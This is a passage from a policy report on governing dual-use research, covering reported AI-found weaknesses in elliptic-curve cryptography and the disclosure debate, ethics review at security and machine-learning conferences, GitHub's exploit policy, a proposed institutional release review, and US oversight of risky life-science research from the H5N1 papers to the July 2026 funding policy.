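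The list was uncertain evidence. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance did not call the listed methods broken, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. But the New York Times soon reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. The NSA could hardly have avoided giving a hint, because operators need to know what to replace and any list that tells them also shows attackers where to look.

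People without inside knowledge got conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, an older method, were affected. Valsorda thought RSA might work as a temporary replacement, and the NSA's guidance suggested that RSA with 3,072-bit keys could.

Soghoian (2026) criticises the silence for this reason in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its one statement, and he understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy. He fears that organisations will take down important systems by rushing the change. Naming the affected method on 2 December would have given attackers little that they couldn't learn from Valsorda's public analysis a day later. The case for withholding the attack method is much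 stronger.

### The remedy and its limits

The remedy is to replace the affected cryptography with the post-quantum standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI say do not share the weaknesses. The two companies plan to move their own critical systems first and finish moving all their systems in the first half of 2027. Google had already set a target of 2029.

The government's own move will take longer, although it began before these findings. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed it up, and Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, instructed agencies to carry it out. Matishak and Martin report that the most important systems must change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, while the rest have until 2035. NIST now plans a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move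 to quantum-resistant encryption*, operators have to list everywhere they use the old cryptography, update what they can, and decide what to do with equipment that can't be updated. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use the new standards.

These dates fall long after any normal embargo would end. Even the companies' own target could mean a wait of more than six months, whereas Google and Anthropic now plan to allow 30 days for most serious software flaws.

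Replacing the cryptography also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. For those messages, keeping the attack method secret may be the only protection. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because most systems can stop accepting the old kind once they have switched to a new one.

### Findings that companies described more openly

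Companies were more open about other weaknesses AI found that autumn. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk. Google DeepMind could name the affected system at little risk because US standards had stopped allowing 1,024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, and longer keys had been available for decades. In the earlier illustration's terms, *p* was already high because most defenders had already switched. Owners of old equipment who had not switched needed to know that it was at risk.

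Anthropic published its other finding in full on 30 November. Its papers weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards, but contained no practical attack. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic first showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. Soghoian writes that outside cryptographers judged the results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

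Publishing made sense here, because organisations are about to spend years installing these standards and other researchers need to test them first. But the papers also cast some doubt on the remedy. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run, in the same week that the government told everyone to adopt them quickly. NIST remains confident in them, and an attack that may work now is a stronger reason to switch than a theoretical doubt is to wait. The sensible precaution is to install systems whose cryptography can be replaced again.

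### Secrecy about results and limits on research

The government reportedly wanted to go further than withholding the details. VandeHei writes that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. According to a New York Times report that Digg summarised, the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

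There are conflicting accounts of what happened next. The companies' statement of 5 December announced no pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, writes that Reuters has confirmed a pause at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA is disputing reports that it asked for one.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, opposes slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues for careful disclosure but warns against assuming that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her when they defended testing their models' ability to break codes. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that people trust cryptographic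 systems because those systems have survived repeated attempts to break them.

Her argument against a pause is compatible with keeping an attack secret, but it suggests that the secret may not last. According to the New York Times, Anthropic had known of the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. It is unclear from the report how much OpenAI knew beforehand. If it had no prior knowledge of the weakness, a rival with a similar model could find it independently too.

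In Commey's model of a head start, an organisation tries to replace its cryptography before a hostile group finds the weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that the group needs six months on average and a typical organisation needs three years. Even if the companies never published, the organisation would finish first only about 14 per cent of the time. If the group needed six years, the figure would be 67 per cent.

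The fear of theft is a reason to tightly secure the method and the models that found it. It is a reason to pause research only if further work would give a thief more to steal than it would teach defenders. That is plausible for work that turns a theoretical weakness into an attack that takes few resources, but much less plausible for tests of the post-quantum standards, because defenders need to know about any flaw in those standards before everyone has moved to them.

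### The voluntary review of the early 1980s

The NSA had tried to influence the publication of cryptography before. In the 1970s, academics began to publish strong encryption methods. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, warned that such work could harm national security and sought some form of review before publication. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then brought academics and NSA representatives together in a Public Cryptography Study Group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA voluntarily. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors could refuse.

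One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In *The Case Against Restraints on Nongovernmental Research in Cryptography* (1981), he opposed even voluntary restraint. Three years earlier, the government had briefly placed a secrecy order on an encryption device he had tried to patent.

Some researchers submitted their papers, but the review never became compulsory, and researchers continued to publish openly as the field grew worldwide. In 1989 the NSA objected to an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and the company withheld it. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

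The 2026 arrangement is more likely to last for a while than the one for cryptography in the 1980s. Anyone with mathematical training could write a cryptography paper then, whereas only a few companies now have models that can find such weaknesses, and those companies went to the government themselves. But a voluntary arrangement fails once somebody outside it makes the same discovery, and Chinese developers, whose models anyone can download, are only some months behind.

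Both arrangements also gave an important role to the NSA, which has a conflict of interest because it can use a weakness to read other countries' messages for as long as the weakness stays secret. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep a weakness secret. He doubts that the government's existing process for such decisions covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Outside experts like those who examined Anthropic's lattice papers could do part of this job by checking a secret attack under a confidentiality agreement and telling the public which systems to replace first.

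## Review by universities, conferences, journals and code hosts

A research team usually decides for itself whether to withhold a method or restrict access to its code. Universities, conferences, journals and code hosts may review that decision, but at different times and with different powers.

| Reviewer | When | Powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Before the experiment | Can demand changes or refuse approval | Covers research on people, so often not malware or attack code |
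| Conference or journal | After the team has done the research and submitted a paper | Can ask for changes or reject the paper | Cannot stop the team from publishing elsewhere |
| Preprint server | When the team uploads the paper | Can decline to post it | Does no peer review |
| Code host | Usually after someone has abused the code | Can require a login or remove the code | Cannot recall copies |

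### University ethics boards

Ethics boards exist to protect the people who take part in research. Their rules grew out of medical abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US doctors left men with syphilis untreated. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve all government-funded research on human subjects, and universities generally require its approval for other human-subjects research too. A team that writes ransomware and runs it on its own machines has no human subjects, so the board may have nothing to review, even though a leaked copy could harm thousands of people.

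Boards can also misjudge studies that do involve people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel, without its developers' consent, to test whether they would accept it. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers did not seek approval beforehand. When peer reviewers told them to contact their IRB, the IRB decided that the study did not involve human subjects. IEEE S&P, a leading conference, accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after a public outcry.

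Most boards have no members who understand security research, so they depend on what the researchers tell them. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that some teams said as little as possible to get approved easily. Another described waiting about three months for a reply. Some universities outside the United States have no board. Companies often have none either, so company researchers sometimes work with a university partly to use its board.

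The ACM CCS conference tells authors that board approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show that they acted ethically. The usual guide for wider questions is the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapted medical research principles to computing and covers harm to people who never took part in a study. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and not replaced it.

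### USENIX Security's rules

The four leading computer security conferences are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 of their calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call in 2013, and the other three had done so by 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, partly in response to the Linux study.

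USENIX Security made an ethics section mandatory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20 per cent of papers in the first of that year's two submission cycles, mainly because the section was missing. A presentation at the CSET workshop quotes the chairs as saying that they rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions for breaking submission rules of any kind, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. Authors evidently learned to include the section, but that doesn't mean they thought harder about ethics. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section.

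USENIX Security 2026 required an analysis of everyone the research might affect, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Authors also had to attest that their plans for after publication were ethical, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. This attestation is more relevant to dangerous artefacts than most ethics rules because it covers what happens to the work once it is public.

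The rules for 2027 are looser. USENIX, the association that runs the conference, says in its call for papers: "Ethics appendix is no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)." Reviewers still assess the ethics of the research and its implications, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, leaving more time for studies with new or serious risks.

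That should save effort on routine papers, but it relies on authors to recognise risky ones. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the worst problems arise in papers whose authors don't realise ethics applies. The team recommends keeping the section mandatory and letting authors exempt themselves by answering four short questions about who the work affects, how it affects them, what would reduce the harm, and whether to proceed.

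The "Open Science" appendix is still mandatory, unlike the ethics section. In it, authors say how to get their artefacts or explain why they can't provide them. USENIX accepts that authors may have to keep some artefacts private, for example because of a licence, "adversarial risk" or possible harm to people in the study. The call does not define "adversarial risk", but it presumably covers the danger that attackers will use an artefact.

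### NeurIPS's rules

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, relies on a checklist that authors must submit with their paper. In the guidelines for the safeguards question, NeurIPS asks whether authors have measures, such as usage guidelines and access restrictions, for "responsible release of models with a high risk for misuse". NeurIPS adds that datasets scraped from the internet can be unsafe and that authors should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. These guidelines don't mention attack code or malware samples.

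Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and asks only for a good-faith effort. To answer the question, authors have to consider misuse before they submit, and readers can see the answer because NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the paper. But even for a dangerous model, a usage policy that attackers would ignore can meet the requirement.

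The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) has a firmer rule for papers that expose a security flaw: their authors should follow the affected owner's disclosure procedure. If authors break its code of ethics, NeurIPS can reject the paper, revoke its publication or inform their employers. In a separate announcement, NeurIPS (2026) also requires datasets submitted to one of its tracks to include machine-readable information about their limits and intended use. This information helps honest users avoid mistakes but does little to stop dishonest ones.

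ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language technology conferences, similarly suggests that researchers restrict the release of models and publish defences alongside attacks.

### When a duty to share meets a reason to withhold

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and other groups, describes a team that decides its training data are too dangerous to publish, and a conference that rejects the team's paper because all data must be public. An early version of USENIX Security's policy could have had this effect. According to its *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference would reject a paper, even after accepting it, if the artefacts were not shared publicly and permanently.

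The current rules mostly avoid this conflict by separating publication from review. USENIX wants authors to share artefacts with reviewers where possible, even those that won't be published, and reviewers must keep them confidential. A reviewer can then test an attack tool that readers will never receive. The conference accepts a paper only on condition that its authors release any artefacts that can safely be public.

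In its 2026 template, NeurIPS allows authors to withhold code unless it is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. But it warns that reviewers will look unfavorably on a paper that offers no way to reproduce its results. Authors can offer detailed instructions or a hosted model open only to registered users. A team with a dangerous model could therefore use the managed access described earlier and still meet the rule.

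Giving artefacts to reviewers creates its own risk. To keep reviewers anonymous, USENIX requires authors to share files through links that don't track who opens them. This is reasonable for ordinary code, but it removes the log needed to manage access to working malware. A team could encrypt the files and ask the chairs to pass the password to the assigned reviewers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the discussion with authors, so a team that explains in that discussion exactly why a missing detail is dangerous may reveal the detail.

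### What security papers report

Sri Ramulu and colleagues give the best picture of what authors disclose. They examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, and recorded whether each paper discussed ethics, mentioned telling vendors about flaws, or mentioned an ethics board's approval. Three researchers read the first 30 papers together and settled disagreements, then split up the rest, and the lead author rechecked a random tenth.

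| What the papers reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 of 1,154 | 73% |
| A separate ethics section | 270 of 1,154 | 23% |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 257 of 1,154 | 22% |
| Weighing or reducing risks against benefits | 159 of 1,154 | 14% |
| Board approval, in studies with human subjects | 99 of 116 | 85% |
| Board approval, in other studies | 52 of 1,038 | 5% |

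The gap between the last two rows fits the boards' narrow remit. Most of the papers in the 73 per cent offered proofs, system designs or ways to detect flaws, and reported no specific vulnerability, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The figures predate USENIX Security's mandatory section and leave out any research that a team abandoned or a conference rejected for ethical reasons.

The count does not show how many teams considered withholding an artefact. A team can tell a vendor about a flaw and still release an exploit that works on unpatched machines. The closest measure is the 14 per cent that weighed risks against benefits, but those risks include harm to study participants as well as misuse by attackers.

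### How reviewers act

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom had reviewed papers or served on ethics committees. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most. They said that reviewers judge a paper's ethics mainly from the authors' account and ask for more if it lacks detail. One had rejected papers with poor explanations of their ethics. Another doubted that reviewers could tell whether research had been ethical, as opposed to whether the authors had addressed ethics.

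The interviewees disagreed about whether to publish valuable results obtained unethically. Some would reject the paper at once, while others would publish it as a lesson, since the harm was already done. They agreed that a conference should not publish a paper if publication itself would cause harm, for example by revealing confidential information. The same reasoning applies to a working exploit for an unpatched flaw.

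At conferences with an ethics committee, a reviewer first has to flag the paper. One or two committee members then read it and question the authors. Hantke and colleagues found that these committees can only recommend rejecting a paper, and the program chairs decide. NeurIPS has a similar arrangement, and its chairs reject papers on ethical grounds only in extreme cases.

A paper reaches the committee only if a reviewer flags it. Technical reviewers can overlook problems, so one of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. Decisions also vary between conferences. One interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted.

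The timing is harder to fix, because a conference sees the work only after the team has built the malware or run the attack. Several junior researchers wanted to consult a committee earlier, but senior ones thought there were too few people to offer this. One such service closed because hardly anyone used it. Researchers who don't expect an ethical problem are unlikely to ask for advice, so the institution has a reason to start the review itself.

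Two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees were not worried that authors could take a rejected paper to a lesser venue, because it would have "basically no impact" there and do little for an academic career. The lack of career benefit may deter researchers from unethical experiments, but if the paper contains attack code, attackers can use it wherever it is published.

### Journals and preprints

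Journals have similar powers to conferences. An editor can ask for changes, consult experts or reject a paper. Journals can also accept restricted data, as *Science* did for the Paraphrase Project. But they matter less in computing than in biology, because so much computing research appears at conferences.

Many papers are public before either kind of review begins. Researchers often post a preprint, an early version of a paper, on a server such as arXiv, whose moderators check that it is a suitable scholarly work but do not peer review it. NeurIPS and USENIX Security allow preprints while a paper is under review. Preprints let other researchers use results sooner and give the authors a public date for their discovery.

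Reviewing a paper for dangerous details achieves little once a preprint is public, because anyone can still read the passages that reviewers had removed from the final version. Similarly, Hantke and colleagues' interviewees noticed that when a conference publishes a paper with a warning about its ethics, the preprint circulates without the warning.

Authors in the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027 submitted papers by 25 August 2026 and got decisions on 3 December, 100 days later. If a team told a vendor about a flaw on 25 August and gave it 90 days to write a patch, the vendor would have until 23 November. If the team also posted a full preprint in August, attackers would learn of the flaw almost as soon as the vendor did, and more than three months before the conference decided whether to publish the paper.

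The team could instead post a preprint without the exploit details, or wait until the limit expired. If it mainly wants proof that it was first, it could publish a hash commitment. USENIX normally publishes first-cycle papers after 14 January 2027, but authors can ask for an embargo until the conference opens on 11 August. That gives a slow vendor nearly seven more months, provided the authors don't publish the details elsewhere.

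### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Researchers often put their code on GitHub. In March 2021, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a proof-of-concept exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server. Critics said it had acted to protect Microsoft. GitHub replied that attackers were already using the flaw and that its rules did not allow such exploits, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. SecurityWeek reports a dispute over whether GitHub had treated exploits for other companies' products the same way, with some experts pointing out that it had removed those too.

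GitHub then proposed new rules and asked for comments. The first draft would have banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". The final version, announced in June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits dual-use security research. If people widely abuse dual-use content, GitHub may first require users to log in to see it. The Hacker News (2021) reports that GitHub would remove the content only as a "last resort", and would contact the project's owner where possible.

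The new rule is more favourable to researchers. GitHub justified the March removal on the grounds that attackers were using the flaw. Under the adopted policy, it looks at whether they are abusing the posted code. An exploit for a flaw under attack can therefore stay up if attackers are relying on other tools, although GitHub may find it hard to tell which tool they used.

GitHub's current policy bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to deliver malware to victims or to control infected machines. The listed technical harms include damage, downtime and data loss, but not stolen data, unless "data loss" covers it. The ban excludes content that had a dual-use purpose before anyone abused it. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub defended this approach by pointing out that researchers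 study exploit code to build detectors, and proposed similar rules for software that makes deepfakes.

This policy would probably allow most of the malware collections and attack tools described earlier, because their creators published them for research. GitHub is right not to judge every upload in advance, since it can't easily tell a useful test from a dangerous tool, and a strict rule would remove many useful tests. But its permission doesn't mean a release is safe. Requiring a login is a much weaker check than managed access because anyone can open an account. By the time GitHub sees widespread abuse, attackers have their own copies.

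### A review sequence for an institution

None of these reviewers reliably examines attack code between the experiment and the code's first release. An institution could fill that gap by appointing a release officer, a senior researcher outside the project who can stop a release and consult experts on difficult cases. The sequence below is a proposal. "Evidence" in the last column means a fact the decision-maker can check, not proof that the step prevents misuse.

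| Step | Who decides | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Head of department, using the lead investigator's assessment | Whether to do the project, and whether a less dangerous design would answer the question | Judgement, because nobody knows what the project will find |
| 2. Ethics approval | Ethics board | Whether the study affects people, including software maintainers and users of live systems | Judgement, informed by a list of the systems involved |
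| 3. Before testing | Release officer | Where the team may run, store and upload its files | Evidence, from testing the isolation and checking who can open each upload |
| 4. Discovery of a flaw | Lead investigator, with the release officer's agreement | Whom to warn, and the earliest publication date | Evidence on which products the flaw affects; judgement on how widely to share it |
| 5. Before any preprint, submission or public upload | Release officer | Whether to publish, alter, restrict or withhold each artefact | Evidence on fixes and detection rates; judgement on how many attackers it would help |
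| 6. Peer review | Program chairs or journal editor | Whether to accept the paper, and with what changes | Evidence on whether the results hold up; judgement on ethics |
| 7. Release | Release officer | Whether the files match the approved list | Evidence, from comparing hashes |
| 8. Six months later, then yearly | Release officer | Whether to lift or tighten restrictions | Evidence on patches and known abuse; judgement on abuse nobody has reported |

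The fifth step matters most because it is the last point at which the institution controls every copy. It has to come before the team sends anything to a conference, including an anonymous link for reviewers. The officer could make this judgement using one of the assessment frameworks described earlier and record the reasons in writing. The third step covers uploads during testing, such as the one that made the New York University team's ransomware public.

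If reviewers later ask for something the team has withheld, as they did with the Paraphrase Project, the team should go back to the release officer, because researchers one revision away from acceptance have a strong incentive to agree. The officer has an incentive to refuse, since people may blame an officer for an attack but will rarely notice a useful tool that stayed secret. A team should therefore be able to appeal a refusal to the head of department.

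Partnership on AI warns that researchers may avoid an overly cumbersome review, and recommends clearing low-risk work quickly. If a paper releases only test scores, the officer could approve it within two days without the fifth step's full assessment. High-risk cases might take several weeks, so the team should start the fifth step well before a conference deadline.

A small college may have nobody outside the project who can assess an exploit. Partnership on AI suggests a shared pool of experts who advise under confidentiality agreements. Several colleges could split the cost of one pool, and each college's release officer would make the final decision.

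## How oversight of dual-use research of concern works in the life sciences

Biologists with US government funding have worked for more than a decade under rules that send some dangerous projects to a committee before anyone writes a paper about them. The government adopted these rules during a dispute over two influenza papers, whose risks the authorities debated only after the experiments were finished. In July 2026 it replaced them with a policy that ends federal funding for some research.

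### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on laboratory-modified H5N1 viruses. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) recounts that these viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a stand-in for people.

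The results suggested that H5N1 might also become able to spread between people. Health officials could use the details to watch for worrying changes in wild viruses, but someone else could use them to make a virus with those changes.

The US government, which had helped fund the work, referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the mutations and the details of the methods. The board could only advise, so the decision remained with the authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*. In January, leading influenza researchers voluntarily paused similar experiments, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year.

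A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some clarifications. By then Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard more about how the data could help people who track wild viruses, and the government had found no practical way to share the details with only the right people. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

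Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who sat on the board, later said that the journals, the authors and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not heeded the board's first recommendation. He did not mention that the board reversed that recommendation before either paper appeared. But the board did give its first advice very late, three months after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011.

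### Choosing what to publish, when and for whom

In 2007 the board had already proposed tools for deciding how to communicate dual-use results. Researchers first consider whether the information is new, how directly someone could misuse it, how much skill misuse would require and who would benefit from publication. They then decide on the content, the timing and the audience. The board expected them to publish most work in full.

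| Option | What researchers do | In the H5N1 case |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Release everything at once | The board's final advice on Kawaoka's paper |
| Modify | Remove details, or add context such as safety precautions and benefits | The board's first advice was to remove the methods and mutations |
| Delay | Wait until a stated condition is met | The WHO meeting wanted time to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety |
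| Restrict | Share the details only with people who need them | The government planned such a system but did not set one up in time |

Researchers can combine these options. The board's first H5N1 recommendation relied on combining them, because health officials would have needed the details that the public version left out.

Restricted sharing was the hardest part to arrange. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), *Nature*'s editors decided in 2012 that their general policy would be not to redact key findings or give them only to selected people. Philip Campbell of *Nature* asked who would hold the redacted details, who would decide who could see them, and how a university could keep them confidential. He also argued that redaction prevents proper peer review and follow-up research. The Paraphrase Project later answered his practical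 questions for one dataset, with help from an endowment.

Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, the American government can restrict publication of federally funded research only if it has classified the research or a statute provides for the restriction. Imperiale and the microbiologist David Relman argued that some biology is too dangerous to publish freely but not suitable for classification. Imperiale suggested temporarily slowing access to such information. Others replied that scientists abroad can publish similar results anyway, so governments should concentrate on countermeasures.

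Export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, are poorly suited to overseeing this research because they can make it legally harder to share a result carefully than to publish it to everyone. The main US rules exempt published research, however dangerous it is, but a researcher who agrees to withhold some details may lose that exemption and need a licence to share them with foreign colleagues.

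### The rules from 2012 to 2024

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) on 29 March 2012, as its biosecurity advisory board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. It later issued three more sets of rules.

| Year | Research covered | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | Funding agencies reviewed projects for dual-use risk |
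| 2014 | The same | Universities and other institutions had to review projects themselves |
| 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use pathogens with an enhanced potential to cause a pandemic | A higher-level review before funding |
| 2024 | Many more agents, in two categories | One combined system for DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens |

Under the first two policies, a project needed review only if it used a listed agent, such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, in a listed kind of experiment, such as making it more transmissible. The lead researcher identified the project and took it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee with relevant expertise. If the committee judged that the project was DURC, the university and the funding agency agreed on a plan to reduce the risk.

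If a team expects to learn how a listed bacterium evades a vaccine, its plan might require a weakened strain, extra laboratory security and a review of the draft paper before submission. The government's rules for these plans drew on the board's tools by letting a plan set the content, timing and distribution of the results.

The 2014 policy left decisions about communicating results closely tied to formal publication, though scientists also share them through seminars, preprints and websites. The National Academies' 2017 report notes that there was no agreed standard for weighing a paper's risks against its benefits, and that agencies differed on when researchers had to complete their assessments.

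In 2024 the government replaced the short list of agents with broader categories. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the policy also covered pathogens that threaten crops and livestock. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, called it "a big and important step forward". COGR, an association of research universities, expected its members' committees to have to evaluate substantially more projects. The policy was still narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

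There was little chance to see how well the 2024 policy worked. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days, though the government took more than 14 months to produce one.

### How well the older rules worked

Under the older rules, the US health department's high-level review group had considered only three projects by early 2023, more than five years after the department adopted the 2017 guidance. People who wanted stricter control took this as a sign that funding agencies were referring too few projects. The count could also be low because very few scientists wanted to enhance pandemic pathogens, or because they redesigned their experiments to avoid the review.

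Journals rarely blocked papers either. Campbell said *Nature* had sought a technical assessment of six papers of dual-use concern in 2015 and 2016 and had rejected none because of the risk. After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology created a committee to examine such papers. Imperiale said in 2025 that the society's journals had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity, though they had asked authors for changes. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of what journal review achieved. Nobody has published an assessment of whether the changes made misuse harder.

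Several speakers quoted in the National Academies' 2017 report said the rules were both too broad and too narrow. A harmless experiment could need review because it used one of the 15 listed agents, while a dangerous experiment on an unlisted agent, such as a coronavirus, needed none. The rules also didn't cover institutions without federal funding, and it was unclear whether the government would punish violations with anything beyond a loss of funding.

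The system also relied on scientists to recognise danger in their own work. Tim Stearns, a biologist then at Stanford, wrote that few members of his highly regarded department were familiar with the advisory board or DURC. Imperiale thought journal editors and reviewers were no better prepared, and wanted funding agencies to identify risky projects at the start.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

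The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Research with a biological agent counts as DGOF research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

| Outcome | Meaning |
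|---|---|
| More harmful consequences | The agent does more damage; this includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules |
| Disrupted immunity | The body's defences or a vaccine work less well against it |
| Resistance or evasion | Useful drugs or other treatments stop working, or tests miss it |
| Greater stability or spread | It survives longer, passes between hosts more easily or disperses more widely |
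| Altered host range or tropism | It infects different species or different parts of the body |
| Greater susceptibility | People, animals or plants become easier for it to harm |
| Revival | Researchers recreate an eradicated or extinct agent |

These outcomes closely match the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The new policy differs mainly in that it covers all biological agents instead of a list, and prohibits funding where the older policy required review and precautions. The H5N1 experiments would probably be prohibited from receiving funding today, because they made a dangerous virus more transmissible.

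A second category, "potential DGOF" research, could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences for society, but can still receive federal money after review. The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts, but does not define the "substantial risk" that makes a project ineligible. If two reviewers both estimate a 5 per cent chance that a virus will become more transmissible, one could send the project for review and the other could reject it.

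Under a footnote to the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, reviewers also have to weigh a project's possible harm against any contribution to vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures. They could therefore classify two projects with the same physical risk differently because one is more useful.

The policy also restricts funding for research abroad. Agencies may not fund life-science research in a "country of concern", or research in any other foreign country by an institution or person on a government list. They can fund other foreign research if they judge that local oversight meets US standards.

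### How a project gets approved

The policy gives researchers, their institutions and the government separate tasks.

| Stage | Who acts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Before an application | Lead researcher | Decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF, and attest to the answer in writing |
| Before an application, if the project may be either | Lead researcher and institutional review entity | Complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits |
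| Application | A designated official at the institution | Certify that the application is accurate |
| Agency considers funding potential DGOF work | Lead researcher and institutional review entity | Write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk |
| National review | Independent review body | Recommend whether to fund the project |
| Award | Funding agency | Make the decision and set conditions |
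| During the research | Institutional review entity | Check the plan at least once a year |

The institutional review entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents.

The independent review body is a single panel for the whole government, with experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It is independent of the researchers and their universities but not of the government, because federal agencies set it up and some of its members will be government officials. It should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents "to the extent practicable", so the time limit is not binding. A faster, 30-day review is available for work that is critical to national security or necessary after officials have declared a health or agricultural emergency.

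Under the new policy, the plan to reduce risk must ensure that the team never does DGOF research, whereas the older plans allowed DURC to proceed with precautions. A team might have to change the virus it uses, for example, or drop an experiment.

Researchers must keep checking their work after it begins. If a project unexpectedly becomes potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, they should stop and reassess it. If it may have become DGOF research, they must stop at once and notify their institution and funding agency within 24 hours.

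Each year, the review body may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of attestations that a project raises no concern. There is no minimum, so it could audit far fewer. Funding agencies can also spot a mistaken attestation when they read an application.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. Researchers can face these penalties for failing to recognise and report DGOF work, as well as for lying. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for up to three times its losses when someone knowingly obtains money on false terms.

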